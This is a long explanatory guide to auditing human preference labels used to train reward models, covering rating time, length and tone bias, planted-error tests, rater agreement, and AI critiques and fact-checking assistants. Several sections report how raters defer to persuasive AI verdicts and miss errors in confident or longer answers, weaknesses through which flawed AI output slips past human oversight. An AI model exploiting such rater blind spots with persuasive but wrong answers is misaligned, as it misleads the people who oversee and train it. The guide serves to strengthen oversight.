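| 5. Planted-error items | Raters miss most errors, especially in assertive answers | The planted errors were unusually hard to spot |
| 6. Expert re-rating with no time limit | Raters' mistakes lean towards the cue | Experts and raters want different things |

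### Logged time against reading time

A rater who judges a pair of answers totaling 1,100 words in 40 seconds would have to read 1,650 words a minute, about seven times the average speed, to finish both. Even at 300 words a minute, the top of the usual range, the pair takes three minutes and 40 seconds to read, so the rater must have skipped most of it.

Logged time often includes breaks, so it is an upper limit on reading time and can't prove that a rater read everything. If the logged time is too short to read the answers in full, the rater must have skipped some of the text. The main exception is a rater who has already read one of the answers in an earlier comparison, as the lawyers in the legal study had.

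The minimum time should depend on the material. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey about programming with AI, used the structure of its questionnaire to estimate that an attentive person would need at least four minutes. The median time was 9.8 minutes, and applying the threshold did not change which results were statistically significant. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a project on reasoning about durations, required at least five seconds per task. That may be enough for a very short question, but a person can read only about 20 words in five seconds.

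Time filters remove some bad work but miss much of it. Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, had crowdworkers judge 30 documents each, with no other quality control. Those who finished in under 500 seconds, or less than 17 seconds per document, all scored below 80% accuracy. But most of those who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds scored anywhere from 60% to 100%. The researchers concluded that a minimum time can remove people who judge at random, but that time alone isn't enough to judge quality.

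A strict filter can also remove good raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared pairs of AI-written stories of about 500 words each. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest rater would have had to read more than 550 words a minute while also answering six questions about each pair. The researchers kept this rater, an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace.

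They also checked that removing the fast rater changed the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, less than removing some of the slower raters did. This shows that the fast rater didn't distort the results, but it is weak evidence that the rater read carefully. The seven raters chose the reasoning model's story 55% of the time on average, so removing someone who chose at random would have shifted that figure by only about one point.

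A low time is better treated as a reason to look closer. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which had people rate AI-generated images for harm, flagged raters who took under 20 minutes in total and then examined their times on single items. It treated runs of items rated in under 10 to 15 seconds each, broken up by occasional long pauses, as a sign of low-quality work. Those pauses can raise a rater's average time enough to make it look reasonable.

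### Whether time rises with length

The second test compares the time each rater spends on short pairs with the time the same rater spends on long ones. Pooling the raters can mislead, because if slow raters happen to get the longest pairs, time will appear to rise with length even if no rater spends more time on longer pairs.

At an average reading speed, every 100 extra words should add about 25 seconds. Suppose a rater takes 60 seconds on pairs of 400 words and 75 seconds on pairs of 1,200 words. The rater spent only 15 seconds on the extra 800 words, a rate of 3,200 words a minute, and so must have skipped nearly all of them.

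It helps to remove long breaks first. CH-Wang and colleagues left out times more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median, where the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the times.

Kaufmann and colleagues report a benchmark from MultiPref, in which four people judged each comparison. For the typical rater, time and length correlated at 0.47, so raters generally took longer over longer text. But a correlation doesn't show how much longer they took. A rater who adds 15 seconds for 800 extra words could have a perfect correlation of 1, so a developer should also calculate the seconds added per 100 words.

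Under the assumptions used earlier, a rater who checked every claim would need 8.4 minutes per 100 words in addition to reading time. A rater who adds about 25 seconds per 100 words is probably reading everything and looking up almost nothing. That rater would pass this test and could still miss most factual errors.

### What a fast choice means

A quick choice may mean that the rater relied on surface cues or that the choice was easy. In the invented backup example, a rater who knows that a byte is eight bits might correctly reject answer A within 20 seconds, while another might pick it just as fast because it has a table.

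Psychologists often explain quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it passes a threshold and then decides. When one option is much better, the evidence builds up faster and the person decides sooner, so a fast choice should indicate a strong preference.

Kaufmann and colleagues built their training method, ResponseRank, on this idea. They sorted each rater's comparisons into eight bands by text length. Within each band, they paired comparisons and trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores in the comparison the rater had decided faster. If a rater took 60 seconds over one pair of answers and 150 over another of similar length, the model should show a wider gap in scores for the first pair.

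This worked when the researchers simulated the response times, and ResponseRank matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. It failed with the real times from MultiPref. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2, the standard test of reward models.

| Information about the strength of each preference | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 52.6 |
| Random values | 47.7 |
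| Response time | 47.2 |
| The rater's own statement ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Real response times did no better than random values. They were also almost unrelated to how much the four raters agreed. The correlation for a typical rater was −0.08 (negative means that faster choices had more agreement). Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying again with simpler tasks, without extra questions for raters. Until someone does, a developer has little basis for giving fast labels more weight as confident choices or for deleting them as careless ones.

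Slowness is no more reliable as a sign of care, since de Langis and colleagues found lower agreement when raters took longer to read. The results of the last two tests are a better guide to interpreting a fast rater's speed. If two raters average 60 seconds, but one catches 70% of planted errors and the other catches 10%, their speed should clearly be interpreted differently.

### How well length alone predicts the labels

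The third test is to predict that the longer answer wins every time, regardless of content. The share of labels this rule gets right shows how well length alone predicts the raters' choices. The same test works for other cues, such as the number of headings or citations.

Measurement specialists call this kind of check discriminant validity. It means making sure a measure doesn't track something it shouldn't. The practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) didn't report checking their labels this way.

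Most datasets will probably show some preference for length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 commonly used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer. A result of 55% is therefore not unusual, and even a much higher figure doesn't prove bias, because length and quality can rise together, as they did in the legal study by Yang and colleagues.

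A result near 50% doesn't rule out a problem either. If half of the raters pick the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half pick the shorter one 80% of the time, a rule that always picks the longer answer will match half of the labels. Testing the rule on each rater separately would reveal the two groups, but it takes many labels from each. With 100 labels from one rater, chance alone can produce a result from 40% to 60%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 47% to 53%.

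The developer can also combine this test with the logged times. Suppose that, among pairs of similar length, the rule matches 70% of each rater's fastest choices but 55% of the slowest. Raters may be relying on length when they hurry, or the longer answer in the fast pairs may have been so much more complete that the choice was easy. Someone still has to judge the quality of the answers to tell which explanation is right.

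### A regression that includes quality

For the fourth test, experts rate the quality of both answers in a sample of pairs. The developer then fits a logistic regression, which estimates the weights, or coefficients, in a longer version of the earlier formula for raters' choices:

Log-odds of choosing A = (a × A's lead in quality) + (b × A's lead in length) + (c × A's lead in formatting) + (d × A's lead in assertiveness)

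Suppose that a is 0.60 per point on the experts' five-point scale and b is 0.30 per extra 100 words. If two answers are equal in quality, formatting and tone, but A is 100 words longer, the odds of choosing A are e^0.30, or 1.35 to 1, so raters choose A about 57% of the time. If A is 300 words longer, they choose it about 71% of the time.

The two coefficients also show how much extra length offsets a difference in quality. Since 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2, an extra 200 words make up for a full point of quality. A developer may find that easier to judge than a coefficient. If one point is the difference between a correct plan and one with a serious mistake, very little extra length is needed to make up for the mistake.

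The main weakness is that expert ratings are imperfect. If longer answers tend to be better and the ratings miss some of that quality, the effect of the missed quality will appear in the regression as an effect of length. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.5 and 60% of the variation in the experts' scores reflects real quality. In a linear version of the formula, raters who ignored length completely would still seem to give it about a third as much weight as quality. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces this problem. The regression can also understate the raters' bias, because experts who like long answers will rate them higher.

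Published regressions show how much the estimated effect of length depends on the choice of measures. Chen and colleagues had no expert ratings of quality to include in their estimate. In later turns, when people rated two answers from the same model, the gain for a typical increase in length was only 1.8 points out of 100, compared with 5.6 in the first turn. The first-turn gain was also 1.7 points larger on controversial topics, so a coefficient from one mix of prompts may not hold for another.

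*Preferred, Not Safer*, the study of clinical answers, included quality ratings from clinicians. It fitted separate models to 5,168 comparisons. The model based on accuracy and harmlessness had a pseudo-R² of 0.551 (a measure of fit, where 0 means no better than a constant guess), and the one based on "surface" features had 0.588. The paper concludes that surface features explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices. But those features included the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, which require reading the answer and knowing the subject, so only length was a surface cue in the sense used here.

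The two groups also overlap in most of what they explain. All the features together gave a fit of 0.731, so adding the surface group to the safety ratings raised the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface group raised it by 0.14.

The individual choices in the same data are more reassuring. Clinicians rated the chosen answer as less accurate than the rejected one in 2.1% of comparisons and as equally accurate in 36.9%. When they saw a difference, they therefore chose the answer they rated more accurate about 97% of the time. The negative link between preference and safety described earlier appears when the paper compares whole models, which clinicians had tested on different cases. However, each clinician both chose an answer and rated the answers, so a clinician who liked an answer may have rated it higher on everything. An audit should therefore have different people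 make the choices and the ratings.

### Planted errors in two tones

In the fifth test, the developer adds items to the raters' normal work that each contain a claim experts have confirmed is false. To test the effect of tone, the developer writes two versions of the same wrong answer and shows each rater only one. In the backup example, the assertive version would be "The copy takes five and a half hours," and the cautious version would be "The copy should take about five and a half hours, but this may vary."

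Raters should mark any errors they find as well as choosing an answer, because someone who misses the error can still pick the right answer by luck. If they catch the error in 40 of 100 independent items, the standard error is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 30% and 50%. That is precise enough to show that raters miss many errors, but comparing the two tones takes more items. If raters catch 55 of 100 errors in cautious answers and 40 of 100 in assertive ones, the gap is 15 points with a standard error of 7, so the true gap could be from about 1 to 29 points. The developer would need nearly 400 items in each tone to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, such as 50% against 40%.

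The developer also needs correct answers in both tones, because raters may flag a cautious answer just for sounding unsure. If raters wrongly flag 20% of correct cautious answers and 5% of correct assertive ones, a general suspicion of cautious answers could account for the whole 15-point gap.

The result applies only to errors like the ones planted. A wrong date is easier to look up than a missing exception in legal advice, so the planted errors should copy mistakes that the developer's own models make. If raters recognise the test items, they will take more care with them and the catch rate will be too high. A low catch rate also doesn't show whether the raters lacked time, knowledge or interest.

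### Experts with no time limit

In the sixth and most direct test, experts judge a random sample of the original comparisons with as much time as they want and without seeing the raters' choices. The developer can use the experts' quality ratings of that sample in the regression.

Re-checking labels can reveal many missed errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-checked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as factually consistent with their sources. People reviewed possible errors suggested by an AI model and found factual inconsistencies in 128 summaries (26%), although some suggestions were too unclear to settle.

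Other labels hold up much better when checked. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a trained in-house team rated AI answers, and a more experienced team re-rated 210 of them. Judged against the second team's ratings, the first team's labels were 91% accurate on average and above 84% on every quality. However, the labels were heavily skewed towards some values, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. If 85% of answers deserve the same label, a rater who gives it every time will be 85% accurate.

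An accuracy figure doesn't show whether the raters' mistakes favour longer answers. Suppose experts re-rate 200 comparisons and disagree with the raters on 60. If the raters' mistakes are unrelated to length, and the experts favour long and short answers equally, the raters should have picked the longer answer in about 30 of the 60. Picking it in 42 would be about three standard errors above that, which is strong evidence that the raters favour length more than the experts do, even though the two groups agree on 70% of the sample.

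This still assumes that the experts are a sound standard. Experts can also skim and favour length, as some of the lawyers may have done. To tell a considered judgement from another first impression, the developer can ask the experts to record which claims they checked and what they found.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Raters who follow the same surface cue will agree with each other, so a high agreement rate does not rule out labels that rest on that cue. Many projects report this rate and treat a high figure as a sign of good labels.

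Suppose that the better answer is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. Careful raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(0.70 × 0.70) + (0.30 × 0.30) = 58%

Hurried raters ignore quality and pick the longer answer 80% of the time. Two of them agree more often:

(0.80 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 68%

The hurried raters are right only half of the time, yet their labels look more reliable.

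*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a fairly high correlation, 0.61 to 0.63, with the average of the other four. But the crowdworkers' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.006 to 0.072 with the experts' averages, so the two groups were measuring almost unrelated things.

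The experts' ratings depended partly on which system wrote the summary. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article was summarised and hardly at all on the system, so they were of little use for comparing systems. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, but it wasn't length, which had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the crowdworkers' ratings. The groups also differed in more than expertise, because the experts worked in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second. The result shows that consistent raters can all measure the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that a surface cue was responsible.

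Filtering by agreement can make a shared bias worse. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, five people did each task, and the researchers repeatedly discarded all the work of the crowdworker with the lowest competence score until agreement reached 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is a sensible way to remove people who click at random, but if the score depends on matching the other raters, and four of the five judge by length, it will first remove the rater who checked the facts.

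Agreement among raters still carries some information, since it improved the reward models in the ResponseRank experiments more than any other signal. It helps distinguish clear preferences from close calls, but it can't show what the preferences depend on.

### What attention checks catch

An attention check is an item with an obvious correct response, such as an instruction to select a particular option. It identifies people who aren't reading at all. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, removed more than 350 people who failed multiple quality or performance checks.

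Passing attention checks is much weaker evidence. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that people can easily tell the checks from real questions, so they can pass them and still do the task badly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a project that labelled German TikTok comments, one candidate passed the checks but barely agreed with the others on one of the two questions, with an average agreement score of 0.13, where 0 is chance. The researchers noticed only because they had also measured agreement.

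Written reasons are harder to fake by skimming. The Community Alignment team asked for them on 28% of comparisons in the main phase, had auditors grade them, and removed raters who repeatedly gave poor ones or seemed to have used AI tools to write them. A reason such as "B converts bytes to bits correctly" is good evidence that the rater checked the answer, while "A is more detailed" could come from a glance. Raters can also choose on impression and make up a plausible reason afterward, so auditors should confirm that the reason is true.

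Passing an attention check is also weak evidence that a rater checked the facts. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters nearly always noticed when an answer belonged to a different prompt, but those in the second stage missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

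## How to spend limited rating time on checking

A project with 1,000 hours of rating time has time for 12,000 comparisons at five minutes each or 2,000 at 30 minutes. The larger set has less random error. If raters are evenly split between two models, the result will be within about one percentage point of the true split with 12,000 labels and within about two with 2,000. But extra labels don't reduce the bias from a shared preference for long or confident answers, and five minutes leaves raters no time to check anything in a pair of 500-word answers.

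### More items or more minutes

Take the same pair as before, with 40 claims and one decisive error that could be anywhere. Reading and deciding take 5.6 minutes and each check takes two, so:

Errors found = number of comparisons × (minutes per comparison − 5.6) ÷ 2 ÷ 40

| Minutes per comparison | Comparisons in 1,000 hours | Checks per comparison | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |
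| 15 | 4,000 | 4.7 | 470 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 12.2 | 610 |
| 86 | about 700 | 40 | about 700 |

With a fixed amount of rating time, raters find more errors in total if they spend longer on each comparison, because every new pair takes 5.6 minutes before the first check. Most of the gain comes by 30 minutes per comparison. At 86 minutes, raters find about 15% more errors than at 30 but cover only a third as many prompts, so 30 minutes is a reasonable compromise for a developer who also wants a variety of prompts.

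The calculation assumes that raters spend the extra minutes checking, which the lawyers in the legal study mostly didn't. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which covered eight kinds of task, taking much longer didn't consistently make people more accurate. Extra minutes are worth adding only along with some of the changes described below. Five minutes may be plenty for labels about taste or layout, which a developer can collect separately.

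Rating time can also go to more raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated thousands of ways to divide a fixed number of ratings. When the goal was to match the majority view, adding items helped more than adding raters. Capturing the full range of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. Their data covered questions such as whether a comment is toxic, where several opinions are informative. But when the task is to find a factual error, five raters with five minutes each make no checks, while one rater with 25 minutes can make nearly ten.

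Broukhim and colleagues suggest using AI ratings to decide where to assign extra raters, because people agreed more on the pairs that AI models clearly told apart. This could save money on questions of taste, but it's riskier on factual questions, since people and AI models may agree because the same surface cue influenced both.

### Allowances that fit the item

A developer can decide what share of the claims raters should check and use the earlier formula to set the time limit, instead of setting one limit for all comparisons. To check a quarter of the claims, raters need about 14 minutes for two 250-word answers, 26 for two 500-word answers and 50 for two 1,000-word answers.

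Checking time depends on difficulty as well as length. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters took about 2.4 minutes to judge whether a single sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. In later experiments with sentences that an AI fact-checker was less sure about, they took about 4.2 minutes per sentence, although most of these raters also had AI-generated material to read. The two minutes per check used above is therefore slightly low for ordinary sentences and may be half of what hard ones need.

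Any time estimate will be wrong for many pairs, so raters should be able to extend the time at the same hourly pay. They should also be able to answer "could not verify" when they can't settle a claim. That answer is more useful than a guess, especially if they name the claim.

Giving raters the option to say they can't judge an answer isn't enough to make them use it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), programmers hired by OpenAI could decline any piece of code. They declined 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English, yet the researchers found that the programmers sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess" but asked raters to avoid it and counted it as incorrect. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, but in a labelling project it would encourage guessing, so raters should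 be paid the same for an honest "could not verify" as for a verdict.

The developer should then send the unverified pairs to experts. If the developer drops them instead, the remaining labels will cover mostly easy facts, and the reward model will learn little about the hard ones.

### Correctness before preference

Raters should say whether each answer contains an important error before they say which answer they prefer. Raters who have already picked a favourite may be inclined to excuse its mistakes. In the study of tone described earlier, overall scores tracked errors more closely when raters had also marked errors. This supports the recommendation only indirectly, because the two groups differed in whether they saw a list of errors, not in the order of the questions.

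Asking separately about errors and ease of reading also gives the developer two labels. In the backup example, a rater can record that answer A has a serious error but is still easier to follow. The developer can keep A's layout as a good example without rewarding its wrong copying time. The extra question takes a few seconds once the rater has checked the answers.

### Marked passages and written reasons

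A rater can also mark the passages that influenced the choice. CH-Wang and colleagues' raters took 455 seconds per pair when they did this, compared with 419 when they only chose an answer. Over 2,000 comparisons, the extra 36 seconds add up to 20 hours.

The marks were useful for training. The small AI model that had written the answers rewrote the passages that raters disliked, one at a time from left to right. Each rewrite produced a new training pair, with the edited version marked as the better one. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these pairs and another on the plain choices, then had four people compare the results.

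In people's choices between answers, the copy trained on edits earned an Elo rating of 1,634, and the copy trained on plain choices earned 1,465. That 169-point gap means the copy trained on edits would win about 73% of the time, though the 95% interval is wide, from just over 50% to about 81%. The edits produced 1,303 training pairs from 277 marked answers, but the extra pairs explain little of the advantage, because the model still reached 1,620 when trained on only 277 of them.

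These results show that marked passages can make a chatbot's answers more popular, but not that the answers became more accurate, because the only measure was which answer people or an AI judge preferred. Raters also rarely marked the same passages. For checking, the main benefit of a mark is that a second person can see exactly which sentence to look at.

Written reasons have a similar benefit. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers made over 10,000 judgements of whether web pages were relevant to a search, and some had to give a specific kind of reason for each judgement. Experienced workers who gave reasons took almost no extra time, and their judgements were more reliable. Judging relevance is quicker than checking facts, and newcomers may be slower, so a project with long answers should expect written reasons to take some extra time. It should also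 ask for reasons that someone can check.

### Sources, smaller parts and experts

Where two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so raters should start there. In the backup example, one answer says five and a half hours and the other says 45. A rater who starts with that conflict finds the decisive error in one check instead of searching through 40 claims. This takes no extra time, but it misses any mistake that both answers share.

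Links to relevant sources save raters time searching, and in the experiment with long stories, quotations helped judges more than extra seconds did. Someone has to find the sources first, but if a project has many answers to the same prompt, one person can collect the sources once for all of them.

Several raters can split the work of checking a long answer. If four raters each check ten of the 40 claims, but all read both answers for context, the extra reading adds about 14 minutes to the original 86. Each rater has a smaller job, but nobody is responsible for checking what the answer left out or whether its parts fit together.

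Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. An AI model split questions into parts and left the parts it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual searches and 25 on questions about long stories. It did not rise on three tests of spotting deception, probably because the parts dealt with what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. Each figure is based on about 30 questions at most.

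Experts are expensive, so they should get the items that other raters can't settle. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour. If an expert at that rate recognises three-quarters of the claims in the 500-word pair and looks up the other ten, the comparison takes about 26 minutes and costs $53. A non-expert at $15 an hour needs 86 minutes to check everything, which costs about $21. Using experts to check facts that anyone can look up therefore doesn't save money, but they may be the only people who can judge whether legal advice misses an exception.

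### AI critiques

A rater can read a critique, an AI model's list of possible problems in an answer, instead of finding every error unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of long texts, either alone or with eight AI critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the summary's writer had deliberately made hard to notice.

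People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. Using critiques took only slightly longer, mainly because people had more problems to write down. Raters didn't simply accept every critique, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reported problems valid with critiques and 73% without. Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

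McAleese and colleagues then tested critiques on harder material. They trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code and compared it with programmers from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers. The programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and could run the code, but CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. The researchers attributed this mainly to the programmers' short reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs.

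CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. When programmers started from its review, they removed some of the false alarms, and the final reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. But the programmers added new comments less often than they kept or deleted existing ones. A rater who mostly edits an AI model's list is unlikely to find an error that isn't on it.

In another test, people rechecked ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, 24% of the answers deserved a much lower rating, compared with 6% when a second rater judged such answers without a critique. The comparison favors the critiques because CriticGPT had already picked out suspicious answers for the first group. Still, it suggests that critiques are an easy way to choose which labels to check again.

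### Fact checks with and without a verdict

A fact-checking assistant can show raters its evidence, reasoning and verdict, or only some of these. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of such an assistant against giving raters no help. Their assistant broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out short quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict.

The table covers 280 sentences that the assistant was least confident about. The last figure for wrong verdicts is an estimate derived from the other results.

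| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

Raters with the full version did best when the assistant was right and worst when it was wrong, despite several warnings that it could be mistaken. Quotations alone helped less, but didn't mislead raters when the verdict was wrong. Even with a bonus for accuracy, raters who saw the verdict followed it too often.

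The best results came from using people only where the AI was unsure. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Passing its low-confidence sentences to groups of raters raised this to 89.3% when the raters were unaided and 91.3% when they had quotations. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, those without help were more accurate than before, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The version with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate than no help. Developers therefore can't assume that an assistant that helps in one test will keep helping.

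Quotations don't clearly save time. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured the speed and accuracy of 80 people judging claims written to be hard to judge. People who read ten passages from Wikipedia took 2.5 minutes per claim and were right 73% of the time. People who read ChatGPT's explanation took one minute and were right 74% of the time. People with no help were right 59% of the time.

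The explanation looks like the better deal until it's wrong. Then people were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had the passages. When it was correct, the figures were 87% and 79%. From these we can work out how accurate the assistant (p) has to be before explanations do as well as passages:

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

p = 0.70

ChatGPT was right about 78% of these claims, just above the threshold. Today's models would do better on average, but raters are looking for mistakes that an AI model has already made, and an assistant built on a similar model may make the same ones. Shi and colleagues found that errors were more closely correlated between two AI models (0.60) than between people and a model (0.41).

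Showing people ChatGPT's case for and against each claim made them trust wrong explanations less, but they did no better overall than with the passages. They also did no better with the explanation and the passages together than with the passages alone.

### Over-reliance with newer models

Newer AI assistants can still mislead raters. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people in the summer of 2026. One group saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short justification. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority vote of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time with Sonnet's suggestions. A second form of help, in which Gemini 3 Flash split the task into parts, had a similar effect, lowering accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%.

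Most of this doesn't show in overall accuracy because people also copied the correct answers. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, probably in part because Sonnet couldn't search the web. In the only task where people chose between two AI replies, neither kind of help changed accuracy by more than about four points. The researchers can't confirm that they assigned people to groups at random, so some of these differences may come from who was in each group.

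Xu, Dahmani and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the suggestions were correct, but did not rise significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

AI help can work better when the task consists of clear requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for a court to rule against someone who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. People with an AI assistant generally did better than people alone or the assistant alone, and they relied on a wrong recommendation in only a few cases per requirement.

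Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that raters may always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them a persuasive answer, which would defeat the purpose of having a person involved. On current evidence, the safest design shows quotations with links, hides the assistant's verdict, and records the rater's own view before revealing any critique. Asking for that view first should help, but the studies above didn't test it.

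A developer should also test how often raters follow bad advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos on their own, then again with an AI model's scores in view. The researchers had secretly changed up to three of the AI scores for each video. A labelling project could run a similar test by adding a few misleading quotations or false critiques to its planted-error items.

### Rubrics or comparisons

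The lawyers took less than half as long to compare two answers as to score one with a rubric, but which method is faster overall depends on how many answers a project has for each prompt. At the lawyers' typical speed, scoring ten answers takes about 47 minutes, while comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons and about 86 minutes. The two methods take about the same time for six answers, although a developer can save time by comparing only some of the pairs.

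Yang and colleagues also pooled the lawyers' judgements for each task. The rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order of quality, while those from rubrics averaged only 0.15. Two answers of different quality earned the same number of points on about three-quarters of the rubric criteria. A preference for longer answers may explain part of the comparisons' advantage.

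A rubric leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. One for the backup plan might give points for the copying time, the six-step limit and plain language, but none for warning staff not to delete the originals too soon. A rater comparing two answers can still notice that warning. But a comparison doesn't record why an answer won or whether either was correct, so nobody can check the judgement afterwards.

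The biggest advantage of a rubric for factual work is that its author can do the research once. If the rubric includes the fact that the copy takes at least 44 hours, a rater can mark answer A wrong in seconds without knowing how many bits are in a byte. With only two answers per prompt, writing a full rubric may take longer than checking the answers. Listing three or four essential facts and then comparing the answers is probably a better use of the time.

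### A plan for 500-word technical answers

Suppose a company has $35,000 to collect labels on pairs of 500-word technical answers. Raters earn $15 an hour and experts $125. The main comparisons have an average target of 30 minutes each, with no hard timer:

- 4.6 minutes to read the prompt and both answers
- 20 minutes for eight checks at 2.5 minutes each
- 1 minute to decide
- 1.5 minutes to mark a passage and write a reason
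- about 3 minutes to spare, which pays for extensions on harder pairs

| Use of the budget | Items | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training raters and running a pilot | – | 100 | $1,500 |
| Main comparisons | 1,500 | 750 | $11,250 |
| Planted-error items | 150 | 75 | $1,125 |
| Second ratings of the same pairs | 150 | 75 | $1,125 |
| Experts prepare the planted errors | 150 | 25 | $3,125 |
| Experts judge pairs that raters could not verify | 150 | 75 | $9,375 |
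| Experts re-rate a random sample with no time limit | 60 | 60 | $7,500 |
| Total | | 1,160 | $35,000 |

Before the rater starts, an AI tool lists the claims in both answers and finds quotations from reliable sources. It gives no verdicts. For each pair, the rater then does the following:

1. Read the prompt and both answers.
2. Check up to eight claims, starting with any on which the answers conflict, and mark each one true, false or "could not verify".
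3. Say whether each answer contains an error that would matter to the user.
4. Choose the better answer, mark the passage that decided it and give a reason in one sentence.
5. Extend the time if necessary, or send the pair to an expert.

Raters' accuracy depends heavily on which claims they check. If they picked eight of the 40 at random, they would check the decisive one 20% of the time. If they then recognised the error in four cases out of five and guessed in all other cases, they would choose the right answer in 58% of pairs. If the list included the decisive claim 60% of the time, they would choose correctly in 74%. The 60% is a guess, and the pilot should measure it.

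Raters should work without the tool in one comparison out of ten, so that the company can see whether it helps. In a third of the planted-error items, the tool should show a quotation that seems to support the false claim. If raters catch far fewer of those errors than of the other planted errors, they are trusting the quotations without opening the sources.

The expert sample has only 60 pairs, so if the agreement rate is 70%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 82%. A sample this small will reveal only a serious problem. The 150 planted-error items will give a more precise estimate, with the overall catch rate measured to within about eight percentage points. The company could enlarge the expert sample by running fewer main comparisons, but it would have to give up about 17 comparisons for each extra hour of expert time.

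The rater time alone would have been enough for 12,000 five-minute comparisons, eight times as many as the plan provides. If the company also wants to know which tone or layout people like, it should collect those labels separately, preferably on pairs whose answers have already passed the accuracy checks.

After the first 200 comparisons, the company should look at the planted errors that raters missed. If raters ran out of time before reaching them, the company should allow more minutes and accept fewer pairs. If raters stopped after ten minutes, more time won't help, so the company should ask for better evidence of checking or find other raters. If raters checked the right claim and still got it wrong, the company should send those subjects to the experts.
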